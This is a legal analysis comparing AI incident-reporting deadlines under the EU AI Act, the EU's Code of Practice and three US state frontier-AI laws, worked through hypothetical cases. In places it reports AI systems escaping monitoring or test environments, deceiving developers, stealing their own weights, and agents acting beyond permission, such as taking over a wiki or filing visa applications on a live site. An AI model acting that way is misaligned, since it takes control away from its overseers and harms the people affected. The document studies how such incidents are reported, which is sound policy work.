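Annex III of the Act includes AI systems for triaging emergency patients. Suppose one gives low priority to a woman with sepsis, who waits five hours and loses a leg. If earlier treatment would have saved the leg, this is serious harm to health, and the reporting deadline is fifteen days, or ten if she dies. The Commission's draft contains a similar example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses the illness.

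Different rules apply if the software is a medical device, as software that assesses symptoms may well be. For AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would report the lost leg or the death under the device rules instead. The provider therefore has to determine whether its product is a medical device before it can choose a tier.

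Suppose an AI system that balances the load on a regional electricity network misreads a sensor and shuts down three substations, cutting power to about 200,000 homes for nine hours. The disruption is serious, but engineers restore everything, so Article 73 probably requires no report if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. If a surge had destroyed a transformer that takes two years to replace, the disruption would be irreversible and the reporting deadline would be two days.

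Under paragraph 9, if the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The CER and NIS2 Directives both require a first notice of significant incidents within 24 hours. In its draft, the Commission concludes that only rights violations remain reportable under the AI Act for all AI safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. That would remove the systems most likely to cause an irreversible disruption from the two-day tier.

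This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, where the exemption depends on whether the provider is subject to the other law. The network operator is subject to it, but the software company that sold it the system may not be. Earlier in the draft, the Commission expects a provider who learns of an operator's NIS2 report to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident. Until the final guidance resolves this, a cautious software company would file within two days.

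Even on the narrow reading, some grid faults still fall under Article 73. The Commission's example is a system that decides where to cut power during a shortage and uses a stand-in for household income, so that poorer districts repeatedly lose supply. If this happens in one country, the provider has up to fifteen days to report it. Under the other laws, a network operator has 24 hours to report an ordinary but significant blackout.

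**Biased benefit decisions.** An Irish company sells a system that helps public agencies in four other member states decide who receives disability benefits. The system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants with foreign-sounding names. Annex III covers such systems, and discrimination on that scale should meet the Commission's strict test for fundamental rights. Because the harm spans four countries, the reporting limit is probably two days instead of the fifteen that would apply in a single country.

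It is unclear who committed the breach. If each agency discriminates through its own decisions, there are four operators, and none of them acts in three states. If the breach lies in the company's flawed design, it began in Ireland and harmed people in four other countries, which is enough for the two-day limit to apply. The Commission wants authorities to interpret "act or omission" broadly, to include anything causally related to the system, which favours the two-day limit. The company would report to the authorities in all four countries. If it had also developed the model inside the system, it would report to the AI Office instead, within the same limits.

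### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The company that developed the underlying model may have a separate duty under Article 55, which sets no deadline in days. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident refers only to AI systems, so it doesn't specify what the term means for a model.

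The Code of Practice fills both gaps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The deadlines are in Measure 9.3 of its Safety and Security chapter (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

| Type of harm | Article 73, for high-risk systems | Code of Practice, for models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
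| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate tier |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate tier | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The lack of a tier for widespread infringements means that two companies can have oddly different deadlines for the same discrimination. In the benefits case, the company would have two days to report as provider of the system. If a different company had supplied the model and learned of its part in the discrimination, it would have fifteen days.

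The five-day tier covers cyberattacks and thefts of a model's weights, including theft by the model itself. Under the glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), unauthorised access to the weights is enough, even if nobody copies them. The glossary does not define "serious cybersecurity breach", so developers must decide for themselves when a breach is serious. The wording is not limited to attacks on the developer, so if criminals use a model to break into a bank and the developer finds out, the break-in could start the five-day period.

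A signatory must report a theft of model weights in half the time allowed for a death, even though the theft may have hurt nobody. The best explanation is that the danger continues, because thieves can run the stolen model without its safeguards and the developer cannot get it back. The Code seems to give more weight to future harm than Article 73 does, although it keeps the Act's order for everything else.

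Measure 9.3 also differs from Article 73 in smaller ways. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough in every tier, whereas under Article 73 it is enough only for deaths. The Code also allows developers to miss the deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase that Measure 9.3 doesn't explain.

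By the deadline, the developer must supply seven kinds of information to the best of its knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended
- what harm it caused and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The root cause analysis can wait for a later report, as can related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no deadline of their own and appear only as background to an incident that did happen. This order suits emergency response, because the authority first learns what happened and what it might do about it. It is less helpful for learning, because the rules do not require a near miss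 to be reported to the AI Office unless a serious incident follows.

If similar incidents follow within the reporting period, the developer may include them in the report on the first incident, as long as that report still meets its original deadline. This saves work and could make a pattern easier to see. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, which the Code defines as the point when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the remaining risk. A developer that is slow to adopt these measures can therefore postpone the final report, but it must still provide updates every four weeks.

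On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting these incidents. Digital Policy Alert says the template's fields follow the Code's list of required information. The Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This should reassure a company that has only a few days to report and doesn't yet know whether it was at fault.

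### The legal weight of the Code

The Code is voluntary. Until harmonised European standards exist, Article 55 of the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker protection than the "presumption of conformity" that Article 55 reserves for companies that follow those standards, which means regulators will assume they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the Code's legal effect when it describes signatories as enjoying that presumption.

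Developers may also comply by means other than the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that have not signed it report to the European Commission on how they intend to comply. The Code's limits of two, five, ten and fifteen days do not bind Meta, which declined to sign, so its only deadline is "without undue delay". The Commission would probably judge a delay against the Code's limits, but it would have to show that the particular delay was undue.

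A signatory to the Code that misses a reporting deadline does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complied. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

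The five-day tier has the weakest support in the Act because the harms that define a serious incident do not include cybersecurity breaches. If thieves copy a model's weights and no listed harm has followed, a signatory to the Code must still report the theft because it committed to do so, but a developer that has not signed could argue that it has nothing to report.

It is also unclear when providers must report incidents involving unreleased models. Recital 115, an explanatory passage of the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire life. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes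 a test environment and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that providers had a duty to report the Hugging Face breach but may not have to report future incidents.

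## The 24-hour rule for imminent danger in US state laws

In the EU, the deadline for a report depends mainly on the harm an incident has already caused. California, New York and Illinois also set a deadline based on the danger an incident still poses. When a critical safety incident carries "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", a frontier developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to alert an appropriate authority. All three laws word this rule identically, except that New York spells out the number.

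The 24-hour rule applies only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a model's cyberattack has destroyed $2 billion of property and is about to destroy more, but nobody is in such danger, the developer keeps its ordinary deadline.

### Two deadlines and two recipients

California's 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The 24-hour warning goes to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. This can be any police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A developer whose model is attacking a hospital's computers might call the FBI. In the ambulance case, the company might call the emergency services in the four cities still running its software.

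Summaries of the laws tend to miss that the 24-hour report goes to a different recipient. The National Law Review says California's deadline for notifying OES shrinks to 24 hours, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives a similar impression of the Illinois rule. A company that relied on either might file a state form when it should call the police.

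The open wording makes sense because a dangerous AI incident could call for the police, a health department or a grid operator. But it leaves the developer to work out whom to call in the first hours of an emergency. California's rules on chemical spills are more specific. A business reports a spill to its local agency, the OES warning center and, if necessary, 911, according to ESCI EnviroServices' training slides, *Spill & Release Reporting* (2025). A default recipient like the warning center would spare AI developers from having to decide whom to call. OES may already count as a public safety agency. If so, one message to it could meet both deadlines, but only if OES is appropriate for the particular danger.

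The laws do not specify what the 24-hour warning must contain, so a phone call would be enough. They also do not clearly make the warning confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law if the developer submits them to OES, and the other two states protect reports to their own designated offices. Those protections do not cover a warning to a city police department. Other exemptions for police records may cover it, but a cautious company might want legal advice first.

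### Whether the ordinary report is still due

A Californian developer that has warned the police probably must still report to OES, though the statute leaves some doubt. It makes the 15-day reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, a phrase lawyers use when one rule gives way to another. This could mean that the warning replaces the report, or only that the warning takes priority, since a developer can easily do both.

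Legislative staff thought developers would owe both the 24-hour alert and the ordinary report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, explains that developers would still have 15 days to file the ordinary report after alerting law enforcement. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), repeats the point, but its opening summary gives the deadline as 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat, which suggests that the alert would replace the ordinary report.

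The law's other provisions support requiring both a warning to the police and an ordinary report to OES. OES must review developers' reports and produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. If a warning to the police replaced the report, the most dangerous incidents could be missing from that summary. A developer can also protect itself with little effort by filing both, because the ordinary report need only be about a page long.

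New York has the same "subject to" wording, which raises the same doubt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill filed in May, puts the two duties in separate sentences and makes neither subject to the other, so both clearly apply.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
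| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the urgent warning | Appropriate authority | Appropriate authority | Appropriate authority |
| Ordinary duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The 24-hour rule makes a warning arrive up to 14 days earlier in California but only two days earlier in the other states, so under-classifying an incident can delay the warning far longer in California. This difference should matter less once the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. A developer covered by all three laws will have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and will have little reason to wait another twelve days before reporting it to California.

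New York's law also makes it easier for officials to sort incidents again after they are reported. The New York State Senate text lists severity and "potential ongoing risks" among the factors the state's office may consider when passing a report to other agencies. In California and Illinois, officials who pass on a report must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the laws do not mention the incident's severity at that stage.

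### How California arrived at two tiers

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have set a single deadline of 72 hours for developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Imminent danger mattered for penalties instead. A developer could have been fined if its model posed an imminent risk to public safety, just as it could if the model had killed someone. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

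Its successor, SB 53, also began with one deadline, but a much longer one. In early July 2025, the bill gave developers 15 days to report to the attorney general. The Assembly committee compared this with the 72 hours in New York's bill and asked whether an effective response required prompt reports. It also asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a 24-hour deadline for reports to a different recipient, because the police could act faster than the attorney general. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon.

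The July wording was stricter than the final law, requiring disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours". Legislators later removed "as soon as practicable", so a developer can now wait the full 24 hours after recognising the danger without breaking the rule. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes "immediately" in every tier.

The committee's amendments would also have tied penalties to the danger. A company that unknowingly broke the law without endangering anyone would have faced the lowest penalty and had 30 days to correct the violation. The highest penalty would have applied to a company that knowingly broke the law in a way that created a danger of death. By September, legislators had replaced this scale with a single maximum of $1 million, down from $10 million. The amount still depends on the severity of the violation, but the same maximum applies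 to a late warning about a continuing attack and a late report on an incident that is over.

Legislators had also moved the ordinary report from the attorney general to OES by then. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the 15-day limit was inflexible, because a developer might not know all the facts in that time. The bill already largely addressed this objection by letting developers amend a report after filing. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

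New York probably took its 24-hour rule from California. When the Assembly committee compared the two states' bills that September, it mentioned an exception for imminent danger only in California's, but New York's law now contains California's sentence on that exception. Illinois followed, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law as modelled in significant part on the other two.

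### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An imminent danger starts the 24-hour period only if it comes from a critical safety incident. Legislators considerably narrowed the definition of that term while considering SB 53.

| Kind of incident | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights | Reportable whether or not anyone is hurt | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
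| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm must result | Harm must result |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
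| A model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer for the first time | Reportable | Removed |

The committee's September analysis lists the new harm requirements among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then adopted the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of them require actual harm.

The 24-hour rule therefore usually doesn't require a developer to warn anyone if nobody has been hurt yet, however close the danger is. It can still prevent further injuries, as in the ambulance case.

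Only the deception category clearly allows a warning before any harm, but it requires the developer to make the difficult judgement that the model's behaviour demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must then decide that someone could soon die or be seriously injured.

The final law's narrower definition excludes the committee's own example, a model that had helped to develop a bioweapon. In July, such a model might have qualified by reaching a danger threshold for the first time. The final law has no such category, and an unused weapon has not hurt anyone, so the developer would probably have no duty to call the police until someone fell ill. The committee nevertheless repeated the example in September, in the same document that recorded the narrower definition.

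Even then, the duty might not start with the first victims. Suppose three people have died from a pathogen that a model helped to design, and thousands more have been exposed. If a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, the incident does not yet qualify under that category. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, reads the threshold this way in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. A court might instead decide that the risk materialised when the attack began, so the first deaths count. That reading would make the 24-hour rule more useful, but a developer could reasonably rely on the stricter one.

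### A theft with an attack expected the next day

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that thieves have copied the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has been hurt, but messages the thieves left on a server show that they plan to use the model against hospital computers at noon on Tuesday.

The theft is not yet a critical safety incident in any of the three states because it has not caused an injury and no catastrophic risk has materialised. Even if the theft counts as a loss of control, that category also requires an injury. The deception category does not apply because the thieves, not the model, deceived the developer. The developer therefore has no duty under these laws to warn anyone on Monday.

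At noon on Tuesday, the attack shuts down equipment in one hospital and injures several patients. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it qualifies. If other hospitals are still at risk and the developer realises this immediately, it has until noon on Wednesday to alert an authority.

Under the version of SB 53 that the committee proposed in July 2025, the theft would have qualified immediately. The developer would have had to warn the police by nine on Tuesday, three hours before the attack. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have until Saturday, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and no shorter one for imminent danger.

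A responsible company would call the hospitals and the police on Monday even if the law didn't require it. The lack of a legal duty matters more when the evidence is weaker. If the messages gave no date, for example, managers might hesitate to publicise an embarrassing theft.

An employee might have legal protection for reporting sooner. California protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't require that anyone has been hurt. If storing the weights insecurely counts as such an activity, the law would protect a security engineer who reported the theft on Monday, even though the employer had no duty to report it.

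### What "imminent" could mean

None of the three laws defines "imminent". Its meaning varies from narrow to broad in other areas of US law, and the meaning chosen would affect which AI incidents require a 24-hour warning.

The law of self-defence defines imminence narrowly. In *In re Christian S.* (1994), the California Supreme Court described an imminent peril as one that a person must deal with instantly, and excluded harm expected even in the near future. On that definition, an attack planned for Tuesday would not be imminent on Monday morning. But courts are strict here because the defendant is trying to justify violence, which needs much more justification than a phone call to the police.

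Under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The same test for AI would cover any danger that could hurt someone before officials could act on an ordinary report. A death expected in ten days would then be imminent in California, where the ordinary report may not arrive until day fifteen, but probably not in New York, where it is due on day three.

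The workplace meaning of "imminent danger" suits these laws best, because a 24-hour deadline is useful precisely when the ordinary report would come too late. It would still be odd for the same wording to cover more in one state than in another.

Environmental law allows more time between an imminent danger and the harm it causes. A federal waste law permits lawsuits over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the US Supreme Court excluded waste that no longer posed a danger. Lower courts have accepted cases in which people were already at risk but might not become ill for years. By analogy, a stolen model that can help build weapons would pose an imminent risk for as long as the thieves had it.

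This meaning is probably too broad for the AI laws. The waste law covers material that "may present" an endangerment, while the AI laws require an incident that "poses" an imminent risk. The AI laws also define a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", so an imminent risk should be more pressing than a foreseeable one. October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents also separates the two ideas. According to Hoefer, it defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

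The phrase "imminent risk of death" is also somewhat confusing because it applies "imminent" to the risk, which usually exists already, rather than to the death. If any existing risk of death were enough, nearly every unrepaired fault that had injured someone would belong in the 24-hour tier, leaving few incidents in the ordinary tier.

The laws also do not specify how likely the death or injury must be, so it is unclear whether a developer's estimate of a 5% chance that someone will die that night is enough. The workplace test's phrase "reasonably be expected" suggests that a mere possibility is not enough, but it does not require a 50% chance. A mistaken call to the police usually does far less damage than a missed emergency, so a cautious developer should call even when the probability is fairly low.

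### A 24-hour update when risk rises

California may soon revise its definitions. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with OES, to recommend amendments, including a new definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law and AI has proposed its own amendments, mostly about what developers must report and what officials can do with the information. One would create a 24-hour deadline that does not depend on an incident.

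Large frontier developers currently send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The institute would replace these with quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk and on the risks of automated AI research. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the developer would have to update OES within 24 hours.

In the theft example, the developer would presumably have assumed in its last report that the weights were secure. The theft would raise the risk well above the level in that report, so an update would be due by nine on Tuesday, before the attack. The developer would not need to wait for an injury or predict when one would occur. OES would still have to pass the warning to the police and the hospitals within three hours.

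The main weakness is that each developer would set its own starting point. If a company reported a high level of risk in January, the danger could grow considerably before an update was due. If it used a vague description, such as "moderate", it would be hard to prove that the risk had exceeded that level. A common scale would help with both problems.

The institute objects to the deception category because developers cannot confidently tell whether an incident demonstrates materially increased risk, but its own proposal relies on a similarly uncertain judgement about whether a risk has risen "substantially". However, the institute would make theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks and several other observable events reportable even without harm, so the risk update would mostly serve as a backstop. Business groups would probably resist it, since they told legislators in 2025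 that even quarterly summaries were unnecessary.

A faster warning is also of limited use if nobody has to act on it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law has no emergency response mechanism. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it identifies in a model already in use. The police could use their general powers, but those may be little help if the danger comes from a model running in several data centres.

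### Federal plans

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could replace all three state reporting rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 with other members of both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors aim to set uniform national standards, including for incident reporting. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

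The draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the bill shortened this to 72 hours. The bill would also close much of the gap in the state definitions, because developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if no harm resulted. In the theft example, the 72-hour report would be due at nine on Thursday, almost two days after the attack. Only a faster tier for imminent danger would guarantee a warning before the attack.

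The draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill is narrower but would still override state rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Without a federal equivalent of the states' 24-hour rule, a developer could have more time to report a continuing danger than it has now.

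The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, even one used only by its developer, after finding in writing that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Secretary would therefore also have to decide what "imminent" means, which the state laws initially leave to the developer.

Congress had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027, and bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.

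The White House has moved faster, but without a statute. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, without specifying a number of hours, and move quickly to remedy any harm. It assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. Officials were still building the system when Hoefer wrote about it on 3 November.

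Three federal agencies published the guidance on AI incidents a day after Michael's appointment. It is voluntary, but its definition of a control incident is much broader than the state categories. It covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. Federal officials are therefore asking for reports of many incidents that the states do not require developers to report.

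Federal guidance could eventually replace the state deadlines even if Congress does nothing, because the states can accept a federal scheme set out in guidance documents as well as in laws. Developers in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois would also require the federal scheme to include independent audits, according to the May 2026 amendment. In each state, the federal scheme would have to match both the 24-hour rule and the ordinary deadline, which would be hard to show if it required reports "immediately" without setting a time limit.

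## When the clock starts and how an incident changes tier

How soon an authority hears about an incident depends on when the deadline starts running as well as how long it is. If a company begins a three-week investigation on the day of the first complaint, and its 72-hour deadline starts when the investigation ends, it may report as late as day 24. A 15-day deadline starting from the first complaint would require the same company to report nine days sooner.

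| Rule | What starts the count | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, most incidents | Awareness of the incident; the report is also due immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely | Reasonable likelihood |
| Article 73, deaths | Awareness of the incident; the report is also due immediately on suspicion of a causal link | Suspicion |
| Article 73, two-day tier | Awareness of the incident | None stated |
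| California, 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Not defined |
| New York, 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois, 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| All three states, 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk | Not defined |

### What "aware" and "discover" mean

Article 73 doesn't explain what a provider must know to be "aware" of a serious incident. Its 15-day limit has a purpose only if the clock starts when the provider knows about harm that its system may have caused. A provider could argue that the clock starts later, when it knows its system was responsible, because a serious incident is defined as one in which an AI system led to harm. But the 15 days would then start no earlier than the duty to report immediately, so the limit would hardly ever matter.

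Law firms differ on when the deadlines start. Taylor Wessing (2025) says they start once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, while Freshfields counts from awareness alone. Suppose a provider hears on 1 June that a patient came to harm, and its engineers conclude on 25 June that the software was probably responsible. The report would be due by 16 June if the deadline runs from awareness, but no report would be due before 25 June on Taylor Wessing's reading.

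The European Commission's draft guidance supports the earlier start, at least indirectly, because the Commission expects an initial report while it is still unclear whether a disruption is irreversible. It could not expect this if the two days began only when the provider knew that the disruption met the full legal definition.

EU rules on medical devices are clearer. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023, since revised), national regulators count the deadline from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of a *potentially* serious incident. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it on time. Article 73 has no such rule for doubtful cases.

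California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text at Counsel Stack. A developer might claim that it hadn't discovered an incident until its lawyers agreed that the event met the definition.

The New York State Senate text starts the 72 hours when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that already has the facts cannot gain time by putting off its conclusion. The "or" should be read as whichever comes first, because a determination usually comes after the facts, and counting from the later date would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no effect. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief test, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

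### Whether a fast tier can demand certainty

Under Article 73, the provider needs less certainty about the cause when the harm falls in a tier with a shorter deadline. An injury requires a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which in the Commission's draft seems to mean that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the system had worked. Suspicion of a link is enough for a death. The paragraph on the two-day tier doesn't mention a causal link.

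The device rules require less certainty even for ordinary incidents. A causal link need only be "reasonably possible", meaning the manufacturer cannot reasonably rule out its device as a contributing cause. A device maker that sees a 20% chance that its device contributed to an injury would probably have to report it immediately, while an AI provider with the same level of suspicion could keep investigating until the outer limit.

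New York and Illinois have the opposite arrangement. A reasonable belief starts the 72-hour period, but the 24-hour period starts only when the developer "discovers" the danger. A court might treat the two standards as equivalent. But if it treated them as different, a developer would need to be surer of an emergency than of an incident that was already over before the reporting period started.

A fast tier can work without a lower standard of certainty if the clock starts at an obvious event, such as a power cut, but not if it starts when the company reaches a conclusion that takes weeks. If engineers suspect a continuing danger but need three weeks of analysis to confirm it, a 24-hour deadline that starts at confirmation lets the company wait until day 22 to report it. The state laws would work better if the 24 hours began when the developer had reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent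 danger.

A lower threshold produces more false alarms, but a "more likely than not" standard is hard to defend wherever a late warning does far more harm than an unnecessary one.

### Whose knowledge counts

The outer limits in Article 73 run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that the provider's clock always starts when a deployer, such as a hospital or ambulance service, learns of the incident. It could also mean that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself.

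The narrower meaning fits the article better. Paragraph 5 allows "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" to submit an incomplete initial report, and there the same phrase must refer to a deployer that is doing the reporting. The Commission's draft is inconsistent, since its main paragraph on deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness but its passage on irreversible disruptions refers to the "provider/deployer".

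The choice of reading matters most in the two-day tier. If the deployer's knowledge starts the clock and the deployer takes the full 24 hours the Commission allows for telling the provider, the provider has one day left to report. If the deployer takes three days, the deadline passes before the provider hears of the incident. On the narrower reading, the provider always has two days, but the authority may not receive its report until three days after the deployer knew.

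If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the draft treats it as unreachable and passes its reporting duties to the deployer. A deployer that spends a day preparing its message and another waiting for an answer has used up the two-day period, so it should start its own report while it waits.

A market surveillance authority may learn of a death from the deployer within a day, although the provider has up to ten days to report it. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the authority as well as the provider, and the Commission's 24-hour interpretation appears to cover both notifications. The deployer must first identify the incident as serious, however. An ambulance service will know that a patient died, but it may need the provider's logs to connect the death with the software.

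In the three states, only the frontier developer's knowledge counts. A customer could know about an injury for a month without starting any deadline.

### What one engineer or a monitor has seen

None of the reporting clauses specifies whose knowledge within a company counts as the company's own, but the device guidance does. As Casus Consulting reproduces it, the manufacturer becomes aware when any of its employees or representatives first receives information about the potentially serious incident. A complaint that a support worker opens on Friday evening therefore starts the clock, even if it takes two weeks to reach the safety team. The rule is strict, but an inspector can use the time stamp on an email to check when the clock started.

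That rule is less helpful when the relevant facts are split among employees. One engineer may know that the dispatchers' override failed, while a colleague in customer support knows that a patient died that night. Neither knows enough to form a reasonable belief, but the company as a whole does. Counting their combined knowledge would encourage companies to share information internally, but it could also make a company miss the deadline before anyone there understood what had happened.

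Automated monitoring makes the question more pressing. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's Code of Practice lists software repositories, public forums and social media among the places developers may monitor for patterns of use. A developer that does this at scale will store signs of many incidents before a person looks at them.

If unread alerts never counted as knowledge, a company could delay its deadlines by employing too few people to read them. Counting every alert would expose companies with sensitive monitors to constant legal risk and give them a reason to make those monitors less sensitive. A reasonable compromise, which no AI law contains, would be to treat an alert as known when somebody opens it or after a fixed review period, such as 24 hours, whichever comes first.

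Outsiders often cannot check when a company learned of an incident. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis notes that neither the Commission nor OpenAI disclosed when the report arrived. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before they spoke publicly, but ordinary employees may have known even earlier.

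### When the facts change

Suppose a late ambulance leaves a man with brain damage on day 0, and the company learns of it that day. He dies on day 12, and the company learns of his death on day 14. Article 73 allows up to ten days to report after a death, but it doesn't specify how to count them if the victim was injured first.

| Ten days counted from | Outer limit |
|---|---|
| The company's knowledge of the injury | Day 10 |
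| The death | Day 22 |
| The company's knowledge of the death | Day 24 |

The most sensible starting point is when the company learns of the death. The literal wording favours day 10, because the period runs from awareness of "the serious incident" and the same malfunction caused both the injury and the death. But that limit expired two days before the man died, so a company could not have known that it applied. Counting from the death would be unfair for a similar reason if the news took two weeks to arrive.

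The device rules support the same conclusion. Emergo by UL explains that a manufacturer's awareness date may change if new information turns an ordinary incident into a serious one. That explanation covers incidents that become reportable rather than reportable incidents that change tier, but the same reasoning applies.

A new ten-day period should not extend the original fifteen-day limit. If the company learns of the death on day *d*, it should report by day 15 or day *d* + 10 at the latest, whichever is earlier, so the death shortens the limit only if the company learns of it before day 5. Here the company learns of it on day 14, so the limit remains day 15. The duty to report on suspicion has more effect, because a company that already suspects its software must report as soon as it hears of the death.

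The rules are less clear if the company reported the injury on day 6, before the victim died. A provider that files an incomplete initial report must follow it with a complete one, but Article 73 doesn't expressly require an update after that. The provider must cooperate with the authority's investigation, which should eventually reveal the death. A careful provider would mark its report as incomplete while a victim is still in intensive care.

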